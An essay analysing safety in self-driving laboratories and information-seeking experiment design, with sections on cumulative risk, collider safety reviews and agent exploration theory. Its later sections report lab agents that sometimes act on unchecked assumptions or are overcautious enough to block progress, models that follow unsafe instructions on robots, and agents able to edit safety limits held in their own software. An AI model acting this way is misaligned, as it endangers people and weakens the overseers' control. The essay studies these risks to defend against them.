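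A benchmark with an answer key is also limited to hazards that someone already knew about. Knowing those hazards is most of what a laboratory needs for a reaction that many chemists have run, and a model can remind an engineer to monitor the gas as well as the temperature, which a Gaussian process could not do. But information-seeking algorithms tend to favor experiments such as testing a new material at an untried temperature, where no accident report exists to inform either the model or the answer key.

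### One error, two wrong answers

The same model often predicts both what an experiment will reveal and what it will damage, so one mistake in the model can distort both predictions. In the straight-line experiment, y = θx + noise, the algorithm assumes that the noise variance is always 1. Suppose that high settings heat the sample and the true variance is 1 + x⁴/100.

| Setting x | Information the model expects, in nats | True information, in nats | Harm in units of x² |
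|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.34 | 100 |

A trial at x = 10 does a hundred times as much harm as one at x = 1 and yields the same amount of information. Adding a penalty for harm does not stop the algorithm from choosing such a trial when its noise model is wrong. With a penalty of 0.005 nats per unit of x², it picks x = 9.95 and predicts a net value of 1.81 nats, but the true net value is about −0.15 nats. With the right noise model, it would have picked x = 3, for a net value of 0.85 nats.

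The harm column is accurate only if the damage formula is correct. But heat that spoils the reading may well damage the sample too, and a model that leaves out the heating will then overestimate the information and underestimate the harm at the same settings.

The algorithm also becomes overconfident. After the trial at x = 10, its standard deviation for θ is 0.10, but its typical error is about 1, roughly the same as before the trial. It then uses this understated uncertainty to choose the next experiment.

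Mild trials alone would not expose the mistake. At x = 1 the true variance is 1.01 instead of 1, a difference that would equal one standard error only after about 20,000 readings. At x = 3 the variance is 1.81, which a couple of dozen repeats would probably reveal. An experimenter who works upward and checks the model at each stage can therefore catch the error well before x = 10, with modest harm. This is a good reason to explore gradually even when nobody trusts the formal guarantee, but it applies only if the error grows gradually. An abrupt failure at x = 9 would not affect readings taken at x = 3.

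### A test of the assumptions

The existing experiments mostly test algorithms whose assumptions are known to be true or false. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to test how often engineers' assumptions are true. The test could use equipment cheap enough to destroy, such as small pressure vessels, pumps and battery cells. Before the first trial, the engineers would write down their values for L, the kernel and the noise, using physics, simulations and any language model they like. A second team would then break identical copies to find the real limits and slopes.

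The engineers would next run SafeOpt with its usual rule of thumb, a Lipschitz-only method, and a fixed cap they chose themselves. They would compare both the number of violations and how much each method learned, since an algorithm can avoid violations by never leaving its starting point, while learning little.

As with accident-free laboratory runs, a method would need about 300 series without a breach to support a claim that at most 1% of series break the limit. These would have to come from many different devices, because 300 series on one pump test only a single guess about that pump. Some devices should fail gradually and others abruptly, and a few should have a hazard the engineers were not told about.

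The defenders would be right about equipment of this kind if the stated slopes nearly always exceeded the measured ones and the algorithms still learned more than the fixed cap allowed. The skeptics would have the better case if the stated slopes fell below the measured ones mainly near the limit, or if most of the damage came from hazards nobody had mentioned.

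## Repeated small risks and irreversible harm

Suppose the engineers' models are right and each trial has a 1% chance of destroying the furnace. Over 300 independent trials, the chance of destroying it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep that chance below 5%, the risk in each trial would have to be below about 0.017%.

If an experiment destroys a furnace that the laboratory can replace, the average cost per trial may describe the damage well enough. Averages are harder to defend when the harm is permanent, because no later success can make up for a death. Skeptics therefore doubt that penalties and per-trial limits can handle irreversible harm at all, while defenders reply that the designer only has to calculate the risk over the whole series of trials.

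After 300 clean runs, the risk of disaster could still be about 1% per run, and at that rate a disaster would be very likely in the next 300. It would take about 17,500 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the risk is below 0.017% per run.

### Limits on one trial and on the whole series

A safety limit can apply to the risk in each trial, to the risk over the whole series, or to the average loss. The table compares four plans. The last column assumes that the laboratory replaces whatever it loses and carries on.

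| Plan | Risk in each trial | Risk over the series | Average loss, in furnaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trials that may wreck a furnace | 1% | 95% | 3 |
| 300 milder trials | 0.1% | 26% | 0.3 |
| One harsh trial | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| One trial that may destroy a building worth 10,000 furnaces | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1 |

A limit of 1% per trial allows the first plan and forbids the single harsh trial, even though the first plan is much more likely to wreck a furnace. A limit on average loss treats the last two plans as equally bad, although a laboratory could recover from losing a furnace and might not recover from losing the building. A 5% limit on the whole series allows only the last plan, so whoever sets that limit has to specify which disasters count towards it.

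The risks in a series of trials are not always independent. If a vessel has a 1% chance of a hidden crack that would burst it on first use, and no other fault, the total risk stays at 1% however many trials follow. The total risk is never more than the sum of the individual risks, even when they are dependent, so Zimmer and colleagues could divide the permitted risk by the number of ramps without assuming independence.

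The shares don't have to be equal. A planner could allot 2% to one unusually informative trial and divide the other 3% among the rest. A laboratory that expects to run indefinitely could allow itself 2.5% in the first year and halve the allowance each year after that, and the total would never exceed 5%. But someone also has to decide whose trials count toward the limit. If 100 laboratories each use their full 5% and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one has a disaster is over 99%. That may be tolerable if the disaster is a ruined furnace, but not if it would harm everyone.

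Risks that shrink with experience can still add up to near-certain disaster. If the risk at trial t is 1/(100 + t), it starts at about 1% and keeps falling. After 10,000 trials the average risk per trial is below 0.05%, yet the chance that a disaster has happened is 99%. If the risk is 1/(10 + t)² instead, it starts at about 0.8%, and the chance of a disaster never exceeds 9.1%, however many trials are run. An algorithm that learns from its mistakes therefore has to become safer quickly enough to limit the chance of a disaster over all its trials, and showing that its average risk tends to zero does not prove that it will.

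### Penalizing unpredictable results

Statisticians call some design criteria "risk-aware", but the risk in question may not be physical. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, choose the design x that maximizes

J(x) = U(x) − λV(x)

Here U is the expected information gain (EIG), V is the variance of the information gained across the possible results, and λ sets how strongly the experimenter dislikes that variation. Two experiments can have nearly the same EIG even though one reliably yields information and the other sometimes yields almost none.

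In one test, the setting x = 1 had a slightly higher EIG than x = 0.2, but the information it gave depended much more on the result. A weight of λ = 0.2 was enough to make x = 0.2 the better choice, and at λ = 1, x = 1 became the worst of all the settings.

They also placed a sensor in a square to locate the source of a spreading contaminant. The corners had the highest EIG, but a sensor there could provide little information if the source was far away. As λ increased, the best position moved from a corner to the middle of an edge and then toward the interior, which greatly reduced the variance with a modest loss of information. When they put a building in the square, the risk-aware design was more reliable than the ordinary design at identifying which side of the building the source was on.

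These are real benefits for an experimenter who can make only one attempt. However, V measures the experimenter's risk of a disappointing result, so an experiment that always destroys its sample and always yields the same amount of information has a variance of zero.

In the straight-line experiment, the variance of the information gained is

V(x) = ½ · (x² / (1 + x²))²

which never exceeds 0.5. Moving from x = 10 to x = 100 adds 2.3 nats to the EIG and only 0.01 to the variance. On a dial that runs to 100, the best setting is still 100 for every λ up to about 9, and then it drops abruptly to about 0.25. Shen and Huan report the same pattern in their own version, where x runs from 0 to 3. The variance levels off at about x = 2, so for moderate values of λ the best setting is still 3.

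Their formula also works with other measures of an experiment's value, so a designer could include physical harm in U. Variance would still be a poor guide to danger, because certain harm has zero variance. They suggest extending the method to other measures of risk, such as *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average over a chosen percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst. A 1% chance of 100 units of damage has the same average damage as a certain loss of 1 unit, but over the worst 5% of outcomes the risky option averages 20 units and the certain loss averages 1. A designer who used this measure for harm would give rare disasters more weight, but would still have to apply it to the whole series of experiments.

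### Agents that try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general result about accumulating risk. It concerns agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current situation. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no agent could do better from inside the trap.

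The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose an agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again. A computer could simulate a second environment that matches the real one so far, but in which the eleventh attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent has no evidence that it isn't in that environment, and if it never makes the eleventh attempt, it isn't optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore keep trying every course of action that a computer could specify, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

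If one of those courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which falls toward zero as n grows. With ε = 1% and n = 300 it is 5%, as it was for the furnace.

The agent escapes destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. These results cover known agents including BayesExp and Inq, which explore in bursts that maximize expected information gain. A pure knowledge-seeker has a motive to avoid traps, but the results still apply to these two agents even though they explore for information.

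No self-driving laboratory runs forever or is guaranteed to be optimal in every possible environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that every such laboratory will destroy itself. SafeOpt guarantees only the best design that it can reach safely. The theorem is better read as an argument against promising optimality in every possible environment. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a possibility he could never rule out and never tested.

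An agent that weighs its options by their probabilities can also stop investigating such questions. In an example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Another action gives nothing until some unknown time and then gives 1 at every step, but that time may never come. After a failed test at step 100, the agent estimates about a 1% chance that the second action will ever give a reward. Another test would sacrifice about a tenth of the future value it expects, so it stops testing. This avoids the risk of further tests, but the agent may miss a higher reward.

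### Leaving exploration to a mentor

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who decides what to try and could be a human expert. At each step, Mentee calculates how much it would expect to learn about the world and the mentor's habits if the mentor acted for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

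Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 maze where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three agents with guarantees of asymptotic optimality, which explored until they fell into traps.

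Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best possible behavior, and its safety depends on the mentor's. It can also enter a trap while acting alone if it wrongly predicts that an action will bring a high reward. A mentor who vetoes dangerous actions, which some people would prefer, might miss some of them. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize it as dangerous. For the same reason, a mentor may have little to teach about an experiment nobody has run.

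Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole series of steps, which is the product of its chances at each step. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both tend to zero. The second condition resembles the slope limit L in safe Bayesian optimization, but here the agent does not need to know L.

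A successor paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), adds the goal of earning reward. It describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no agent can tell which is which. A guarantee like Mentee's counts an agent as successful even after it has taken the low-reward action, because the guarantee compares it with a mentor starting from the state the agent has already reached. The 2025 paper compares agent and mentor from the same initial state, and proves that the agent's average shortfall tends to zero.

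That can take a very long time. The bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Without constant factors, the bound on the average shortfall falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps when n is 1 and after 10²² steps when n is 10.

### The collider reviews

Physicists have had to assess experiments where the feared disaster was the end of the world, which would leave nobody to learn from the failure. One was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined whether it could create a black hole, trigger a collapse of the vacuum, or produce a dangerous *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more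 of itself. They stated the risk for the collider's whole planned life of ten years and about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so their figures already included the risk accumulated over repeated collisions.

They relied mainly on physics. A strange-matter disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, the collider to produce them, and the stable form to have a negative charge. They considered each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached Earth. Since none had destroyed the vacuum, they put the risk of a collapse at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

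Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made a similar case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They estimated that cosmic rays have produced collisions equivalent to 10³¹ complete LHC programs. However, anything a cosmic ray creates tends to fly off at high speed, while a product of the collider could linger. To address this difference, they pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a microscopic black hole and have survived.

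This record is excellent evidence for a one-off experiment, because the experiment has in effect already been run. A laboratory that heats a new material to an untried temperature can rarely find such a record.

A second group used the cosmic-ray figures to calculate that the risk of a strangelet disaster over RHIC's ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that this does not follow. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, so if the risk per run equalled the bound, the expected number of disasters would be 1 and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

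Kent also multiplied the bound by the world's population, about 6 billion at the time, to get 120 expected deaths. RHIC would surely not have been approved if it were certain to kill 120 people. British policy on radioactive waste ruled out any risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applied consistently, that standard would limit the risk of killing everyone to about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations count.

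These figures show that the bound alone wasn't reassuring. They don't show that RHIC was dangerous, because the bound was only an upper limit, and Kent accepted that the true risk could be zero. Jaffe and colleagues add that the assumptions needed to get around the cosmic-ray bounds would not make a disaster more likely. A fair objection is that the comparison with radioactive waste ignores the benefits of the research. Kent replies that benefits might justify a risk but could not make it negligible.

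Kent wanted society to agree on limits to the risk well before any such experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it. Jaffe and colleagues had explicitly declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The reviewers' independence was also an issue at the LHC. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), all five members of the 2008 review group came from CERN's own theory division, although the published review lists one of them at an institute in Moscow.

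### The chance that the estimate is wrong

A tiny estimated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the safety argument is sound. The total risk is then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is correct. The example in the first row of the table comes from the paper, and the other rows are variations on it.

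| Report's estimate | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion, with two independent arguments | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Making the risk estimate a thousand times smaller barely changes the total risk, which includes the chance that the estimate is wrong. Adding a second, independent argument cuts the total about 500-fold. For an ordinary risk of 1%, the correction for possible error is too small to matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a remark by LHC reviewer Michelangelo Mangano about probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, the chance of a mistake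 in the calculation is far larger than the calculated risk.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. The second group's strangelet calculation took about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. RHIC had been running for five years when two other researchers found that its safety case relied too heavily on Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because people can only observe a planet that has survived. The risk was still below 10⁻¹² per year in the corrected calculation.

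Sometimes a flaw in a model does cause harm. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The hardest number to justify is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think such a low figure needs its own argument. A physicist could reply that the chance could be far lower than that, because a mistake in a safety argument does not create a way to destroy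 the planet.

Ord and colleagues answer another worry, that this reasoning would forbid everything because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They argue that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers often have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing also has consequences.

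The formula also shows that tighter per-trial limits can reduce a laboratory's total risk only so far. Suppose it runs 300 trials and limits the risk of each, as estimated by its model, to 0.017%, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 5% per trial. If the model is wrong, disaster is almost certain over 300 trials, so this possibility raises the total risk from about 5% to about 6%. Making the limit ten times smaller reduces the total to about 1.5%, but no further tightening can bring it below 1% while the laboratory still runs all 300 trials.

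A separate safeguard can lower the total risk. If a relief valve works 99% of the times it is needed, and its failures are independent of the model and of one another, the total risk falls from about 6% to 0.2%. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent asked for similar independence among people, with one side making the case for safety and the other looking for flaws in it.

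## What working laboratories show

Self-driving laboratories have run real experiments for years, and their records could show whether algorithms in everyday use choose drastic experiments. The evidence so far is mostly reassuring, partly because few of these laboratories try to maximize information.

### Most of them want a better material

In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) tabulated 33 published comparisons, most of them between an algorithm for choosing experiments and a simpler method such as picking at random. In 31 of them, the goal was to improve some property or find the best setting, for example to make a tougher structure, a more active catalyst or a longer-lasting battery. One was a search for nanoparticles with a variety of spectra. Only one was meant to map something, the boundary between two phases of a material.

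The selection rules match these goals. Expected improvement appears in 14 of the 33 comparisons, and a version of it for several goals in three more. Another five use a *confidence bound*, which typically ranks designs by their predicted result plus a multiple of the uncertainty. None of the 33 lists expected information gain (EIG) as its rule.

This count probably understates how many laboratories seek information. Adesiji and colleagues searched for studies of Bayesian optimization and self-driving laboratories that measured a speed-up, and a speed-up is easier to measure when there is a target to reach. Several rows also come from the same study, and only seven involved new physical experiments. The rest replayed old data or used simulations.

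Looking for a better result weakens the pull toward extreme settings but does not remove it. Suppose the strongest alloy so far scores 80. A familiar furnace setting should give 78, with a standard deviation of 5, and an extreme setting should give 50, with a standard deviation of 20. If measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 5, three common rules score the two settings as follows.

| Rule | Familiar setting | Extreme setting |
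|---|---|---|
| EIG about the strength at that setting, in nats | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Expected improvement | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Prediction plus two standard deviations | 88 | 90 |

Expected improvement favors the familiar setting, and the other two rules favor the extreme one. If the standard deviation at the extreme setting were 30, expected improvement would favor it too, with a score of 2.50 against 1.15 for the familiar setting. An optimizer therefore runs extreme trials when the prediction there is uncertain enough. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that the uncertainty estimate can be wrong, because a model that fits the material badly can make a region look worth exploring when it isn't.

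No rule named in the 33 comparisons has a term for risk. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a rule that takes an experiment's expected payoff, adds weighted information, and subtracts weighted cost and weighted risk. This would account for risk directly in the choice of experiment, but a laboratory would have to set the three weights before its first trial.

### Ranges and forbidden combinations

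In most laboratories, people deal with hazards before the algorithm starts, by deciding which options it may choose from. Self-driving laboratories still depend on controlled search spaces, according to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026). The simulated reactions in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) are typical, with temperature limited to 0 to 150 °C and pressure to 1 to 10 bar.

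Limiting each setting to a range doesn't rule out bad combinations. A temperature that suits one solvent may boil another. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (2022), an earlier paper by Hickman and colleagues, extends two planning programs, Phoenics and Gryffin, so that the user can specify forbidden combinations and the program chooses from the rest. The user must know the rules before the first trial, whereas the algorithms in *Anubis* learn from failures which experiments are possible.

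One of the paper's simulated cases was a reaction that attaches chemical groups to C60, a carbon molecule shaped like a soccer ball. The planners searched for conditions that gave a yield of at least 90% at the lowest reagent cost. C60 cost about $84 per gram and the starting material for the other reagent about $2, so the planners saved money mainly by using less C60. In most runs, the best reactions were between 116 and 130 °C. Yield often peaks at a moderate temperature because too much heat destroys the product or produces the wrong one. In such cases, aiming for a high yield steers the planners away from extreme settings, much as the flat ends of the logistic curve did in the toxicology example.

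### What counting prices saved

The clearest evidence that a penalty changes an optimizer's choices concerns money. Schoepfer, Weinreich and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization*, subtract a charge for any compound the laboratory would have to buy. In simplified form, an experiment's score is

I − λ · I_max · (p / p_avg)

where I is its expected improvement, I_max is the largest expected improvement available, p is the price of the new compound and p_avg is the average price. With λ = 1, which they used unless they stated otherwise, a compound of average price loses as many points as the most promising experiment could earn. Once the laboratory owns a compound, its price drops to zero.

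They tested the method by replaying published experiments on palladium-catalyzed reactions. The main expense is the *ligand*, a molecule that binds to the palladium and tunes its activity. The first dataset had 1,728 recorded results and 12 ligands. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| | Ordinary optimization | With prices |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments needed for a yield above 99% | 25 | 40 |
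| Spending by that point | $1,592 | $1,156 |
| Spending after 100 experiments | $2,082 | $1,221 |

Taking prices into account saved $436, or 27%, by the time each method reached the target. (The paper gives 38%, which is the saving divided by the smaller bill.) But the price-aware method took 15 more experiments, and its formula treats an experiment with compounds already in stock as free. If labor and machine time cost more than about $29 per experiment, the saving disappears. The larger saving of 41% after 100 experiments depends on a baseline that keeps buying ligands after it has reached 99%.

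The second dataset covered four reactions with a target yield of 70%. Schoepfer and colleagues report savings of 93%, 68%, 54% and 0%. The baseline is the price of every reagent on the list, because the ordinary optimizer, whose objective left out cost, proposed buying all of them right after its first round. Few chemists on a budget would do that, so the percentages overstate what the method would save a careful chemist.

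In the reaction where the cost-informed search saved no money, the best ligand was also the most expensive, and a high yield was impossible without it. Reaching the target still required buying all the reagents. A penalty on hazardous runs could fail in the same way. If only a hazardous run can reach the goal and the search continues until it gets there, the penalty only delays that run.

Schoepfer and colleagues say that their method can handle any cost, including safety, but they tested it only with prices. Two of its features suit prices better than hazards. First, it counts the price of a ligand only once, whereas a reaction that might explode is dangerous every time it is run. Second, it divides by the average price, so if a laboratory entered hazards in place of prices, a list of reactions that were each ten times as dangerous would lead to exactly the same choices. A team would need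 to change both features before using the method to prevent harm.

### What goes wrong

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, review laboratories that work with gels, polymers and similar materials. They find that the most frequent failures involve violated constraints and models that poorly predict which experiments are feasible. An algorithm may propose a mixture that separates, clogs the dispenser or sets into a gel too early, or a setting outside an instrument's operating range. Overconfident models can keep choosing trials that look promising but fail. Instruments also drift and reagents age, so an accurate model may become inaccurate over time.

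Chen and colleagues don't count these failures, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from their review. But they conclude that how people specify the settings, constraints and goals often matters more than small differences between algorithms. This supports the skeptics' view that specification is the main difficulty, and it comes from researchers who were not arguing about drastic experiments.

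The algorithm chose the mixture that clogged the dispenser because its model did not include how thick the liquid would become, not because a clog would be informative. A clog is a nuisance, but the same kind of gap could let through a mixture that overheats. The damage would depend on the chemistry in the laboratory, and so far most of that chemistry has been the kind in which such mistakes do little harm.

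*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) gives a similar account of the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where racks jam, samples spill and ingredients run out overnight. The laboratory then stops and alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras from bed and try to fix the problem. "We want a better material," says Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, though he also wants to know whether an AI can act like a scientist. The laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still decide the direction of its research. Its best-known error was in interpretation, and *Nature* corrected a 2023 paper from the laboratory after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new.

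Detailed first-hand accounts of physical accidents or near misses in self-driving laboratories are hard to find, and there seems to be no public list of them. Universities publish such lists for laboratories in general. For example, the University of Texas' *lab incidents lessons learned* page includes an exploding column, a chemical fire and two releases of cryogenic gas or liquid, and it links to accounts of deaths at Dartmouth and Yale.

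The lack of accident reports could mean that accidents are rare, that laboratories don't publish them, or that there are still too few of these laboratories for many to have happened. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many experiments were run and how hazardous each one was. Models now write some of the laboratory records, too. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, quotes Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, on her surprise at first seeing a notebook entry written by a model. If the system that plans an experiment also writes the account of what went wrong, investigators will need sensor logs to check it against.

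### When the menu can grow

The first laboratories to use language models kept them within narrow limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes two of the best-known systems, Coscientist and ChemCrow, as working in a "bounded apparatus". ChemCrow had 18 chemistry tools and a workflow designed by experts. The review also cites a 2025 study in which skill at answering scientific questions did not reliably carry over to competence in the laboratory.

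Newer systems can extend what a laboratory can do. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a scientific goal and a description of the equipment to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents identified which abilities were missing, developed them in a simulated copy of the laboratory and refined them on real robots. In one case, when the robot needed a holder for sample vials, the system designed one, printed it in plastic, picked it up from the printer and pressed it into place.

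In the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, and an arm then moved the plate through 19 stages of sealing, transfer and measurement. The reactions came from a fixed grid of 48 combinations, each tested in two wells. The experiment therefore tested whether agents can build new procedures, but not what they would do if they were free to choose the most informative reaction.

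The grid still shows why it matters that the set of available experiments can grow. The brightest wells were in the rows at pH 10, the highest value in the screen, so an obvious next step is to try a higher pH. The dose-finding trials showed how large the reward for a wider range can be. In an ordinary self-driving laboratory, a specialist usually has to add a new procedure or instrument, and may notice a hazard while doing so. An agent that can extend the range itself avoids the wait for a specialist, but it also removes this unplanned safety check.

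Bai and colleagues relied on safeguards outside the model. An operator approved the plan, and the control system would have rejected any later change to the pipetting protocol. Speed limits and force sensors restrained the robots, and people could stop the whole workflow at any time. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions, and conclude that these protections must not depend on the model refusing such instructions.

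Their development work also exposed problems that a limit on designs would not catch. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a step had worked. Agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, and sometimes were so cautious that they blocked progress. A camera could not show how far a needle should descend into a vial, so an operator had to help determine the depth. Bai and colleagues also say that agents work too fast for people to inspect every action. Their collision checks cover only the shapes in the simulated laboratory, and they acknowledge that chemical hazards need additional checks.

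The growing set of options can also include software. In *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware-Software Harness* (2026), agents develop the programs and protocols they use to operate an optics laboratory, guided by the scientific goal and the evidence so far. If a safety limit were stored in one of those programs, the agents could change it. To prevent this, the limit would have to be in firmware or hardware that they cannot edit.

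### Why so few drastic experiments?

Defenders of penalties and limits can cite this record as a success. Laboratories run by algorithms have produced useful materials, and their documented failures are mostly clogs, spills and jams. Adding prices to an optimizer's objective changed its purchases. Restricting an optimizer to a small set of experiments is also a hard limit, so if that restriction explains the good record, hard limits have worked.

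Skeptics can reply that nobody has tested these measures against a strong drive toward information, so working laboratories provide little evidence of how well the measures would restrain one. Most laboratories look for a better product, which often lies at moderate settings. People choose the ranges, the chemistry is usually mild, and researchers have mostly tested penalties for monetary cost.

Current evidence favors the skeptics' explanation for penalties. The best test of a penalty replayed old data and used a cost that anyone could look up in a catalog. The defenders have a stronger case for fixed ranges, which real equipment uses every day. But that case is based on ranges that people set for familiar chemistry, and it is weaker when an agent can propose new ranges.

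More capable optimizers won't necessarily run more drastic trials. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, a method called Sara uses a language model's knowledge of chemistry to choose promising early trials and a Gaussian process to refine them. It matched or beat the final yield of a standard optimizer with far fewer trials. A system that starts with a good estimate of the best conditions has less need to test the extremes. This helps more when the aim is a better yield than when the aim is to learn something no chemist has written about.

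Laboratories could settle much of this with little extra computation. At every step, the software could also record, but not run, the experiment it would have picked without the penalty or limit. If the two choices are nearly always the same, the restriction has almost no effect and its good record proves little. If the unrestricted choice often falls outside the limit, the limit is preventing experiments that the software would otherwise choose. Repeating the calculation with the EIG in place of expected improvement would show how much of the present restraint comes from seeking improvement rather than information.

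Changing the range of permitted experiments would give more direct evidence. A team could double the permitted temperature range, in a simulation or on equipment cheap enough to lose, and see where the new trials fall. If they stay where they were, the chemistry was keeping them moderate, but if they move to the new upper end, the old limit was. Testing a stronger optimizer with the same penalty would be just as useful. If damage rose as the optimizer improved, that would suggest a gap in the penalty, as happened with the penalty that stopped growing at 1 nat.

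Ordinary operating records would help too. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers report unsafe episodes, blocked actions, budget violations and human interventions along with successes. A count of blocked actions is hard to interpret alone, because zero could mean that the planner never proposed anything dangerous or that the check failed to recognize danger. Someone would also have to review a sample of the approved commands, especially those using procedures or parts that the agents had built themselves.
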